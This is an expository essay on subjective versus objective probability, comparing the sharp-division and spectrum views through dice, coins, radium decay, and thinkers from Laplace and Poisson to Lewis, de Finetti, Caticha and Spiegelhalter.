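# Subjective and Objective Probability: Two Kinds or One Scale

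## What probability statements say, and four meanings of "objective"

A probability measures how likely something is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gamblers, insurers, physicists, doctors and weather forecasters calculate probabilities with largely the same rules, but they have never agreed on what the numbers measure. Some take a probability to be a fact about the world, like a weight or a temperature. Others take it to be a person's degree of belief, which may differ from one person to the next. Writers have called these two views "objective" and "subjective" since the nineteenth century, and part of the dispute persists because "objective" has several meanings.

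Consider four everyday claims:

- This die has a probability of 1/6 of landing six.
- A given radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year.
- There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow.
- The opposition will probably win the next election.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with a similar list and asks what would make such claims true. The outcome alone does not show whether a claim was true. If tomorrow is dry, a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain was not necessarily wrong, because the forecast allowed a 30% chance of no rain.

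The claim about the die might be true because the die is a cube of even density with six faces alike, or because about a sixth of a long run of throws come up six. Or it might mean only that the thrower has no reason to expect one face more than another. All three readings give 1/6 for a well-made die, so people can talk about dice for years without noticing that they mean different things.

Physicists get the probability that a radium atom will decay in a given period by measuring how fast large samples decay, since an atom has no faces to count as a die does. But the claim is about a single atom, and it seems to hold whatever anyone believes about radium.

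The meaning of "a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is less clear. In *The History of Emergences*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007) lists four things it might mean: that the meteorologists, given their evidence on fronts, winds and clouds, are 70% certain of rain; that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past; that it will rain for 70% of the period; or that 70% of well-informed meteorologists expect rain. She writes that the official meaning is closest to the second, but each of the others has had supporters among both meteorologists and the public.

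The election will happen only once. Earlier elections had different candidates and voters, so there is no series of repetitions in which the opposition wins a fixed share. Someone who says the opposition will "probably" win has evidence from polls and past results. They may mean that this evidence favours the opposition, or they may simply be reporting how confident they are.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *physical probability*, or *chance*, is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. An *epistemic probability* is any probability that expresses belief or evidential support under incomplete information, so credences are one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidential support, personal confidence and physical probability as three concepts, but describes the boundaries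 among them as "somewhat permeable".

### The rules that everyone shares

The usual rules are those that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set down in 1933. In their simplest form there are three:

1. No probability is less than 0.
2. Something that is certain to happen has probability 1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

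If each face of a die has probability 1/6, the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. When events overlap, we subtract the probability of the overlap to avoid counting it twice. "Odd" and "less than 4" each have probability 1/2, and they share the faces 1 and 3, so the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Kolmogorov also extended the addition rule to infinite series of events. Some philosophers and mathematicians dispute this step, but none of the four claims depends on it.

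*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. For events A and B, where B has a probability above 0,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The probability that the die shows 2, given that it shows an even number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", one can write its probability in two ways, as P(A | B) × P(B) or as P(B | A) × P(A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(B) gives *Bayes' theorem*, after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject appeared after his death, in 1763:

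P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

The theorem matters because people often know how probable some evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and want to know how probable the hypothesis is now that they have the evidence. Suppose that a drawer holds two dice that look alike. One is fair. The other is loaded and lands six half the time. A friend hands one of them over without a hint as to which, and Anna gives a credence of 1/2 to its being the loaded one. She throws it and gets a six. Her credence should now be

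(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The 1/2 she began with is her *prior*, her probability before the evidence, and 3/4 is her *posterior*, her probability after it. A second six would raise it to 9/10. Ben knows the friend and thinks a trick unlikely, so he starts at 1/10. The same two sixes raise his probability to 1/4 and then to 1/2.

Neither Anna nor Ben has made an arithmetic error. Bayes' theorem connects a prior to a posterior, but it doesn't determine the prior. The example also mixes two sorts of number. The loaded die's 1/2 and the fair die's 1/6 describe how the dice behave when thrown, while Anna's and Ben's priors describe what they believe. The formula multiplies the two sorts together without distinguishing between them.

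So the mathematics does not determine what a probability is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the axioms give 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible, but otherwise leave the starting assignment open. Quantities that are not probabilities can also satisfy the axioms. For example, if a whole cake counts as one unit of mass, the masses of its slices obey all three rules.

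### Four meanings of "objective"

When someone calls a probability objective, the word can carry any of four meanings.

A probability is objective in the sense of being *independent of minds* if its value would be the same had nobody ever thought about it. This is the sense in which a chance is objective.

A probability can be called objective because it is *fixed by the evidence*. It depends on what information a person has, but anyone with the same information ought to arrive at the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word this way in the phrase "objective evidential support relations", which are not physical properties of dice or atoms. Whether evidence ever fixes a single number is disputed.

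*Shared among competent judges.* People who know the subject, and have compared what they know, give the same number or nearly the same.

A probability can be objective in the sense of being *answerable to outcomes*, meaning that what happens can count for or against it. This usually takes many cases. For example, if it rains on only 40 of the next 100 days that a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, something is wrong with the forecasts.

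A probability claim can be objective in one of these senses without being objective in the others. Radium atoms decayed at the same rate in the Middle Ages as they do now, so if the figure of 0.0004 is a chance, it was as independent of minds then as it is today. But nobody in the Middle Ages had evidence that fixed the figure, no judges agreed on it, and nobody had an estimate that decay counts could correct. Modern physics has since made the claim objective in all four senses, or as close to that as any claim gets.

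A probability can be shared, and arguably fixed by the evidence, yet wrong about how a particular die tends to land. Suppose a group of experienced players who have never seen the loaded die from the drawer all give a six a probability of 1/6. Many philosophers would add that they ought to, given what they know. The figure can still be tested against outcomes, and an evening's play would probably show that it is wrong for this die.

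Rain forecasts can be answerable to the weather even when forecasters disagree. Two forecasters look at the same charts, and one gives a 70% probability of rain while the other gives 55%. The charts may not single out either number. Still, a few hundred such days will show whose forecasts fit the weather better. Someone who thinks the atmosphere is deterministic, and that no chance strictly between 0 and 1 exists, can make the same comparison.

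The election is the hardest of the four to call objective in any sense. A physical chance of victory, if there is one, would have to exist in a contest that happens once and is decided by the choices of millions of people. Agreement is easy to find, but it may only be agreement among partisans, which is why the definition requires *competent* judges who have compared what they know. The result will be only weak evidence about the forecast, because a win is more likely than not under a forecast of either 55% or 90%. A better test would combine the forecast with others from the same source. In the remaining sense, which concerns evidence, someone who believes that a given set of polls and past results supports one particular number can call that number objective without supposing that any physical chance corresponds to it.

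People who argue over whether the probability of rain is "really objective" may therefore be arguing about different things. One may be denying that it is a property of the atmosphere while another insists that good forecasters converge on it, and both may be right.

### How probability acquired the two words

The mathematics of probability began with gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes when players break off a game early. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, go through a simple case. Two players have staked the same sum in a game to three wins, and one leads 2–1. If the leader won the next round, he would take both stakes, and if he lost, the score would be level and he would be entitled to his own stake back. He is therefore sure of one stake and has an even chance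 of the other, so he should take one and a half.

Probability statements may not involve belief at all. John Norton argues in *Chance Combinatorics* that the seventeenth-century theory took an objective notion of chance from physical devices such as dice, and added a way of counting chances and a rule for turning the counts into fair wagers. By his account, the theory had no notion of chance as a measure of belief and no precise link between the counts and frequencies, and it needed neither to determine which wagers were fair.

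The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a different account in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), arguing that the concept has had two sides since about 1660, one concerned with degrees of belief and the other with statistical frequencies. As Daston recounts in her review of the second edition, "probability" had earlier meant the standing of an opinion supported by good authorities, while Renaissance physicians and alchemists had learned to treat things in nature as signs of other things. Hacking thought that these two ideas fused, so that signs in nature could now support an opinion more or less strongly, as authorities had. Knowledge and mere opinion, once sharply separated, became the ends of a continuum. His critics Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found the same idea of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged that this was a strong objection. It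 weakens his dating more than his observation that people keep confusing the two meanings. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed to label them "probability₁" and "probability₂", but the confusion continued.

For well over a century the confusion did little harm. According to Daston (1989), in *L'interprétation classique du calcul des probabilités*, probabilists from roughly 1660 to 1840 were trying to express mathematically how reasonable men judge under uncertainty, and the opposition between subjective and objective meanings was one of several oppositions they did not see. Pierre-Simon Laplace is the main example. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814, he took the present state of the universe to be the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next, and imagined an intelligence that could grasp all the forces and positions in nature at one instant.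 In such a world, probability is only "a kind of index of the degree of ignorance", as von Plato (2012) puts it in *Classical embeddings of probability and chance*. Laplace accordingly defined probability by counting equally possible cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. He then applied the calculus to errors in astronomical measurement, population figures, insurance and the reliability of witnesses, with no sense that the meaning of probability had changed between them.

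To estimate how often juries go wrong, Laplace needed a figure for the reliability of a juror. He had no data, so he treated every value from one half to certainty as equally probable. Siméon-Denis Poisson objected in 1837 that countless other assumptions would have served as well. He used French court records instead, which showed that juries had acquitted about 39% of the accused from 1825 to 1830, and that the rate in each year was within about one percentage point of that figure. Such a steady frequency seemed to be a fact about France, unlike an assumption Laplace had made because he lacked information.

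Poisson also distinguished *chance* from *probability*. An event has a chance by its own nature, whether or not anyone knows it, while its probability depends on what a person knows. For example, he said, no real coin is perfectly symmetrical, so the chance of heads is practically never exactly 1/2. But for someone who knows nothing about how the coin is made and has not yet tossed it, the probability of heads is 1/2. Tossing it many times will change that person's probability but not the chance. He added that when two people disagree, and one knows everything the other knows and more, it is reasonable to side with the better informed, even if that person is less confident.

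The mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had reached the same distinction. The preface to his *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, in English 2013) includes a letter of January 1836 in which Poisson agrees with him about the difference between "chance" and "probability" and says that he strongly insists on it. Cournot found the word "probability" so ambiguous that he thought of giving it up. He kept it, and used the terms "objective" and "subjective" to separate its two meanings, a measure of our knowledge and a measure of how possible things are regardless of what we know. He borrowed the terms, citing the example of Jakob Bernoulli, whose book on probability had come out in 1713.

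Cournot did not keep strictly to his own division. Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book, complains that Cournot uses "theory of chances" and "theory of probability" almost interchangeably, and defines probability as a ratio of chances. Cournot also held that Bayes' rule gives a subjective result when there is no prior information, and he tried to prove that this result becomes objective once there are many observations.

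Historians usually say the distinction between objective and subjective probability became firm around 1840, and Daston wrote a later paper on this change, *How probabilities came to be objective and subjective* (1994). The date fits Poisson and Cournot well. It fits Britain less well, according to *The objective and the subjective in mid-nineteenth-century British probability theory* (2015). The paper examines five writers, including the logicians George Boole and John Venn and the philosopher John Stuart Mill, and finds that they did not use the two terms as contradictories. Venn tied probability to frequencies in long series of cases. By 1900 the terms were established, but writers still disagreed about what they distinguished.

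One of two competing answers, the *sharp division*, holds that physical and epistemic probability differ in kind. A physical probability, or chance, belongs to some part of the world, such as a die or an atom, while an epistemic probability belongs to a state of incomplete information. On this view, nothing lies between the two, so every probability statement is about one or the other.

According to the *spectrum view*, people use judgement whenever they assign a probability, even for the radium atom, and they always aim at objectivity. Some probabilities get closer to it than others, and those for the atom and the election differ only in degree.

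## The case for two separate kinds of probability

The sharp division between chance and credence is easiest to see with a coin that has already landed. Clara tosses a fair coin, catches it and covers it before anyone can look. Just before the toss, the chance of heads was 1/2. Now the outcome is fixed, so the chance that the coin landed heads is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. But Clara hasn't seen the coin, so a reasonable credence in heads is still 1/2.

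The same proposition therefore has two different probabilities at the same moment, and Clara has made no mistake. As the American philosopher David Lewis put it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), "What's past is no longer chancy." Anyone who doubts that a coin toss involves real chance can substitute a radioactive atom and a detector that nobody has read yet.

Chances and credences also change for different reasons. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, hoping to reach the centre by noon, and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of success might be 42% at the start, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some unlucky turns, rise to 78% by 11:45 and reach 100% at 11:49, when the walker arrives. The chance depends on where the walker is, but a walker who doesn't know the route might keep a credence near 42% for most of that time. Clara's credence will jump to 0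 or 1 when she lifts her hand, although nothing about the coin will change.

### What would make each number correct

A radium atom's chance of decaying, if there is such a thing, would be the same even if nobody had an opinion about radium, but there would then be no credences about its decay. In Lewis's account, a chance depends on the proposition, the time and what the world is like, not on who is assessing it.

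Rudolf Carnap had made a similar distinction in 1945. His *probability₁* is the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis, and *probability₂* is a relative frequency in the long run. John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a logical relation, while Richard von Mises treated it as a frequency. Carnap thought it was futile for their followers to quarrel, because their theories were about two different things and science needed both.

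Neither of Carnap's two concepts of probability depends on anyone's opinions, because even a logical relation between two statements would hold if nobody had thought of it. The concepts differ in how one finds the number. The share of German men under 30 who have lung cancer, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, is empirical, and one finds it by counting. One works out probability₁ within a framework, meaning a language together with rules for measuring support. If radium decayed twice as fast, a given set of measurements would still support a given hypothesis just as strongly.

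Lewis praised Carnap for accepting two concepts of probability but thought he had picked slightly the wrong pair. Lewis replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and long-run frequency with chance, which applies to a single toss or atom even if there are no others like it.

None of this makes epistemic probability arbitrary. Williamson (2005) explains in *Philosophies of Probability* that a probability can belong to someone's state of mind and still be objective in the sense of being fixed by the evidence, as objective Bayesians believe rational credences are. The sharp division is between the mental and the physical, and people who accept it can still disagree about how much freedom a rational person has in setting credences.

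Philosophers and physicists still make much the same distinction. In *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, a paper on quantum theory, Ridley (2025) divides probability into epistemic and physical kinds, and says that rules for epistemic probabilities are prescriptive while theories of physical probability are descriptive. This distinction helps with the covered coin. If the coin landed tails, someone who claims that heads now has a chance of 1/2 has described the world wrongly, whereas Clara's credence of 1/2 is not a description of the coin, and she believes as firmly as she should.

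### Three accounts of physical probability

The argument so far depends on chance being a feature of the world. Philosophers have proposed three main accounts of what that feature is, and each has serious difficulties.

The simplest kind of objective probability is a frequency. Venn, writing about the proportion of boys among births, concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This definition makes probabilities easy to measure but ties them too closely to what happens to occur. A coin that nobody ever tosses would have no probability of heads, and one tossed only once would have a probability of 0 or 1. Every coin with an odd number of tosses would be biased. Even a million tosses would rarely give a fair coin a probability of exactly 1/2, since the chance of getting exactly 500,000 heads is less than one in a thousand.

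Some frequencies also don't seem to be probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a group made up of the article's author, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author's probability of being under seven feet is 1/2.

The mathematician von Mises replaced Venn's finite groups with infinite sequences of results, which he called *collectives*. In a collective, the frequency of each outcome approaches a fixed limit, and that limit is the outcome's probability. The frequency must also approach the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could select using only earlier results. Williamson explains that this second condition amounts to assuming that no betting system works.

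An infinite sequence avoids the trouble with odd numbers of tosses, but nobody has observed one, and any finite run of results is compatible with any limit. The limit also depends on the order of the results. Even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in their usual order, but their proportion tends to a quarter if we rearrange the numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on. Von Mises accepted that his theory gives no probability to a single case. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, had "no meaning at all for us". According to the encyclopedia, it would be equally meaningless for a million people, since a million is also finite. A person also belongs to many groups with different death rates, so someone has to choose which group to count.

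Lewis objected more generally that chances are not frequencies. A fair coin has about a 1% chance of landing heads in exactly nine of ten tosses. That statement makes sense only if the chance of heads can stay at 1/2 when the frequency is 9/10. Frequencies are evidence about chances, and usually good evidence if there are enough trials.

Karl Popper wanted a probability that could belong to a single event, such as the 1/2 probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that probabilities are *propensities*, or physical tendencies. Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier said that a die has a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit. Popper attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, and described it as a tendency to produce a certain frequency in the long run. Ronald Giere later left frequencies out of the definition. In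 Popper's account, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land three in a sixth of a long series of throws, whereas in Giere's it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land three on this throw.

Popper's version comes close to von Mises's and shares its problems. Williamson argues that, despite Popper's intentions, it gives probabilities only to repeatable experiments. Giere's version applies to single cases, but leaves unclear why tendencies of strength 1/6 should produce frequencies of about 1/6. Critics also complain that the word "propensity" names whatever is responsible for the frequencies without explaining it, just as Molière's doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep by its "sleep-inducing power".

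Paul Humphreys raised a further problem in 1985. Bayes' theorem reverses conditional probabilities. Anna used it to go from the loaded die's probability of landing six to a probability of 3/4 that her own die was loaded. A loaded die may well tend to land six, but a six has no tendency to have come from a loaded die, because the die was already loaded or fair before she threw it. If propensities work in one direction only, as causes do, they cannot obey all the usual rules of probability. Some philosophers have responded by changing the rules, and others by distinguishing more than one sort of propensity. Anna's 3/4 still makes sense as a credence, so although the example is a problem for propensities, it gives some support to the idea that we need two kinds of probability.

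Lewis developed the third account, *best-system* chance, in 1994. It ranks theories by how well they summarise a complete record of everything that ever happens. A good summary is simple, strong (it covers a lot) and fits well (it makes the actual history probable). For 10,000 coin tosses, a list of every result would be strong but not simple. "Each toss is independent and has a 1/2 chance of heads" is much shorter and, if the results look suitably mixed, fits them well. The laws of nature are the theorems of the theory with the best overall balance of simplicity, strength and fit, and the chances are the probabilities those laws assign. A rare kind of atom can have a sensible chance of decay even if only one such atom ever exists, because a single law may cover many kinds of atoms. The best theory would leave out the group with the sandcastle, since including it would add complexity for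 almost no gain.

Lewis worried that the right balance between simplicity and strength might depend partly on human psychology. If so, creatures with different tastes could derive different laws, and so different chances, from the same history. He thought the danger was small as long as "nature is kind" and one theory is far enough ahead to win by any reasonable standard. That may be true of the theory that covers radium. But then whether chance is independent of human standards depends on how far ahead the leading theory is, which could vary from one area to another.

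In 2007, Carl Hoefer accepted that human interests help determine which patterns produce chances. For him, the best system is the one that is best for us, expressed in the languages of both science and daily life. There can therefore be a chance that a train will be on time even if no law of nature concerns trains, and a passenger's opinion has no effect on that chance.

Any account that defines chance in terms of what actually happens faces a different difficulty. *The New Principle* (2006), a set of seminar notes, describes a world whose whole history consists of 100 coin tosses with a mixture of heads and tails. It seems possible that each toss had a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and also possible that each had a 1/3 chance and the results were somewhat unusual. A best-system theorist has to say that the history determines which chance the tosses had. Anyone who thinks the same history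 could have occurred with either chance thinks of chance as more than a pattern in events.

### How chance guides belief

If chances and credences are so different, it is not obvious why one should have any bearing on the other. Lewis's answer was a rule that he named the *Principal Principle*, because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's credence before any evidence, and A is a proposition such as "the coin lands heads". X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any further evidence compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. This means that someone who knows the chance of heads, and has no better information about the toss, should have a credence in heads equal to that chance.

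Usually people are unsure of the chance. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. The person's credence in heads should be the average of the three possible chances, weighted by how much he or she believes in each:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

This person is certain that the chance of heads is not 62%, but is still right to have a credence of 62%. This state of mind is hard to describe without two concepts of probability.

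The same calculation works for the covered coin. Clara knows that the chance of heads is now either 1 or 0, and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Her credence in heads should be (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0), which is 1/2.

Evidence is admissible if it affects a person's credence in an outcome only by affecting their beliefs about its chance. Suppose that a coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that you remain certain that its chance of heads is 50%. Your credence in heads on the next toss should stay at 50%, because the earlier results matter only as evidence that the coin is biased. Your certainty may be unreasonable, but that is a separate mistake. Lewis argued that facts about the past are normally admissible, as are facts about how chances depend on the past.

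If a reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads, your credence in heads should move close to 1, even if you are sure that the chance just before the toss was 50%. The report bears directly on the result. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a trustworthy crystal ball that shows a future toss landing heads. Lewis had no general definition of admissibility, although his principle depends on which evidence is admissible. The principle would never apply to anyone who had learned anything if no evidence were admissible, and it would contradict itself if all evidence were.

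Lewis drew conclusions about chance itself from the principle. Once a coin has landed heads, that result is part of the past and therefore admissible. Credence in heads, given that the coin landed heads, has to be 1, so the chance must also be 1. He also derived the result that chances obey the rules of probability. If we update any reasonable initial credences on the complete history of the world up to some time and the complete truth about how chances depend on history, the resulting credences are the chances at that time. Lewis therefore described chance as "objectified" credence. He still held that the two were distinct, because the history and the laws are facts about the world that people may not know.

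The principle does not quite fit Lewis's later account of chance. If the best theory of the world with only 100 tosses gives heads a chance of 1/2 each time, then before the first toss there is a tiny chance that the coin will land heads 100 times in a row. But if it did, a different theory would be the best one, so the run cannot happen if the original theory is true. Given that theory, the principle requires a small positive credence in the run, but logic requires a credence of 0. Lewis later adopted a variant in which credence should match the chance *given that the theory of chance is true*. The correction is negligible for ordinary tosses in a large universe, but it shows that the rule connecting belief to chance depends in its details on what chance is.

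### Keeping only one side

Some writers agree that a probability must be either a fact about the world or a degree of belief, and then reject one of the two.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* that "probability does not exist". He meant objective probability, which he compared to discarded ideas such as phlogiston and the cosmic ether. For de Finetti, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which we can measure by the bets that person would accept. In his view, the covered coin has only one probability, Clara's 1/2, and saying that the chance is "really" 0 or 1 just repeats that the coin landed one way or the other. There are facts about the coin's weight, the toss and the results of earlier tosses, but no further fact about its chance. De Finetti proved a theorem that let him translate talk of an unknown chance into credences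 about series of outcomes.

De Finetti's position avoids every difficulty with frequencies, propensities and best systems. But physicists who measure how fast radium decays seem to learn something about radium, and someone who ignored their results and insisted on twice the rate would seem to be wrong about it. De Finetti had to explain why it seems this way by appealing to how shared evidence brings opinions together. Spohn's *Chance and Necessity* reinterprets de Finetti's position to keep some of our talk about chance. In Spohn's view, objective probability is a projection, which means that people treat something that originates in their own attitudes as a feature of the world.

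At the opposite extreme, von Mises accepted only physical probability. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, revives von Mises's approach without the infinite sequences. In his account, an outcome has a probability only if one can repeat the experiment under the same conditions and the outcome's frequency stays within some margin of a fixed number as the trials accumulate. The margin typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so for 10,000 tosses it is about 0.01. The conditions include the object, whatever sets it in motion and whatever observes the result. Throwing a die onto a table covered in glue is therefore a different experiment from throwing it onto a bare one, and may have different probabilities.

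Vervoort applies this to a case much like the covered coin. Alice has a camera that captures a die just before it comes to rest. For her the probability of a six seems to be 0 or 1, while for everyone else it is 1/6. Vervoort argues that throwing a die with a camera and throwing one without are two different experiments, so these are not two beliefs about the same event. A robot could measure the frequency in each experiment. Similarly, covered coins turn out to be heads about half the time if nobody has looked at them, but every time if someone has already seen that they are heads.

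But this does not determine what Clara should believe. If her coin landed heads, it belongs both to the series of tossed coins and to the series of coins that landed heads. She should bet according to the frequency of heads among tossed coins because she has not seen how hers landed, and that reason concerns her information. A robot could measure the frequency in each series without establishing which one should guide her.

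Vervoort also tries to fit the work of Edwin Jaynes, a physicist who treated probability as reasoning from incomplete information, into his own account. In one of Jaynes's examples, ten good machines each produce one faulty part in six, and one bad machine produces one in three. Each machine's parts go into a separate box. Someone picks a box at random and takes a faulty part from it. The probability that it came from the bad machine is 1/6. Jaynes presented this as the probability of a hypothesis, but a robot that repeated the procedure would find that about a sixth of the faulty parts it drew came from the bad machine. Vervoort could translate the probability into a frequency in this way in every example he examined, and he conjectures that the same will work for all coherent versions of the subjective view.

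The conjecture holds only if we give up many of the probabilities that people use. Nobody can repeat the experiment of finding out whether Newton's theory is true. Vervoort also gives no scientific probability to a particular dictator starting a world war, and the same would apply to the opposition winning the next election. He suggests calling such judgements "likelihoods". The conjecture also risks being circular, because Vervoort counts conditions as identical if they produce the same stable frequencies. When frequencies do not settle, he can always conclude that the conditions were not constant enough.

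Vervoort's answer to the charge that frequentists rely on imaginary experiments is more persuasive. Physicists define an electric field by the force that a small charge *would* feel if someone put it there, and nobody thinks that electric fields are unscientific. He also allows weather forecasts to count as probabilities, because meteorologists have large records of similar days, although climate change prevents the frequencies from settling exactly. He says the acceptable margin depends on the standards of the field.

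So even a strict frequentist can admit that some physical probabilities are more precise than others. A spectrum view requires more, because it places physical and epistemic probabilities on the same scale. Suppose Clara glimpses part of the coin under her hand and raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 0.9. If the coin did land heads, her credence is now closer to the chance, which is 1. But her credence is still a state of mind, and the chance is still a fact about the coin. Anyone who says her second credence is "more objective" has to explain what it has more of, and how there can be degrees between a fact about the world and a state of mind.

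## The view that probabilities lie on a scale from subjective to objective

The physicist Ariel Caticha takes every probability to be a degree of belief, and he thinks degrees of belief can be more or less objective. In *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics* (2012), he proposes replacing the sharp division between subjective and objective probabilities, which he considers a false choice, with "a continuous spectrum of intermediate possibilities". Clara's two credences in heads, 1/2 before she glimpsed the coin and 0.9 afterwards, would be two points on this spectrum.

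Caticha places himself between subjective and objective Bayesians, who both treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with Bayes' theorem. Subjective Bayesians hold that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of belief, and that one person may change theirs just by thinking more. An ideal objective Bayesian has already thought so thoroughly that only new information could change their degrees of belief, and any two such people with the same information would agree.

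### Judgement, better beliefs and rules for learning

In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) argues against the objective school that every probability keeps a subjective element, because nobody can turn information into a probability without judgement, and people judge differently. He defines information as whatever brings a rational person from one state of belief to another, and adds that someone must decide what is information and what is noise before assigning a probability. If one weather station reports a sudden fall in pressure, for example, a forecaster has to decide whether a storm is coming or the instrument is broken. The information need not even be true, as long as the forecaster accepts it.

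Against the subjective school, he argues that some beliefs are better than others, and that anyone who bothers to think takes this for granted. Better beliefs help us cope better with the world, and he finds it plausible that they are better because they reflect some objective feature of it. Caticha (2008) had already placed probabilities between the two schools in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, but without the argument that thinking presupposes better and worse beliefs.

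In *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, Caticha (2014) counts a claim as objectively false if it leads to bad predictions. He does not use "objective" to mean "independent of us". People invented the concept of a chair for their own purposes, for example, yet someone who takes a table for a chair is factually wrong. Of the four meanings of "objective", his use is closest to being answerable to outcomes.

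Caticha also says that the rules for revising beliefs are objective, even though the starting points are not. His main principle is to change beliefs only as much as new information requires. This leaves little room for taste, because there are many ways to change a belief but only one way to leave it unchanged. He derives Bayes' rule from this principle as a special case. He argues that people keep reducing the subjective part of their probabilities as they process more information by the same rules.

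Anna and Ben can test this claim with the die from the drawer, which is either fair or loaded to land six half the time. Each six they roll triples the odds that it is loaded.

| Sixes in a row | Anna's credence that the die is loaded | Ben's credence | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 21 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
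| 5 | 99.6% | 96% | 3 |

Anna's and Ben's probabilities move further apart after the first six, so the subjective part does not shrink at every step. Measured by the ratio of their odds, it doesn't shrink at all. Anna's odds were nine times Ben's at the start and still are after five sixes. But both now have such strong evidence that a factor of nine in the odds makes little difference to the probability.

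They have also assumed that the die must be one of two kinds. Suppose the friend in fact handed over a third die, which lands six a third of the time. If Anna and Ben throw it 300 times, get 100 sixes and follow the rule correctly, both will be more than 99% sure that it lands six half the time. Neither hypothesis is true, but that one fits the throws better.

In *Some discussions on the Read Paper “Beyond subjective and objective in statistics”* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017), Jack Jewson comments on cases where no model under consideration is exactly right. Bayes' rule then favours the model whose predictions do best on a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that happens. A statistician who cares more about other errors could choose another score and revise beliefs differently. Jewson therefore wants statisticians to stop treating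 Bayes' rule as "an objective black box".

Caticha could accept much of this, since he says people design the rules for practical reasons and may improve them. But then the rules are objective in the modest sense that people who share certain aims, such as consistency and learning from data, have good reason to adopt them.

### Three different scales

People who talk about a spectrum of probability may be ordering theories of rational belief, individual probabilities, or the successive values of one probability as evidence comes in.

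Alan Hájek's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a spectrum of theories. At the subjective end, a rational person only has to keep credences coherent and revise them by the usual rule, and so could be certain of almost any absurdity. Other theories add requirements, for example that nothing possible gets a probability of 0, or that credences match known frequencies or known chances. Jon Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism requires people to fit their credences to the evidence and otherwise spread them evenly over the basic possibilities. At the objective end, the evidence allows only one credence, a claim that philosophers call uniqueness. Hájek finds no sharp boundary between subjective and objective Bayesianism.

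This scale ranks theories by how much freedom they leave people in assigning probabilities, so the radium atom and the election have no places of their own on it. The most permissive theory leaves people equally free about all four everyday claims, and the strictest fixes a single probability for each. Only a theory between these extremes can leave people freer about some of the claims than about others.

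The statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks that very few individual probabilities are anything like objective. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), he argues that every practical use of probability involves judgement, and that in most cases there is no true probability to estimate. We can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. He sometimes asks an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads. They say 50% because they trust him, and he then shows them that the coin has two heads.

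Spiegelhalter's main scientific example is a trial from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. British researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 hospital patients to standard care alone or standard care plus the steroid dexamethasone. Among patients on ventilators, fewer died in the group that received the drug. If the drug had no effect, the probability of so extreme a difference was 0.0001. That figure depends on judgement, because calculating it requires assuming that the patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same probability of surviving for 28 days. Neither assumption was true. For instance, patients in the same hospital shared some risks. Spiegelhalter still trusts the conclusion, because the effect was so strong that more realistic assumptions would have made little difference to it or to the decision to use the drug.

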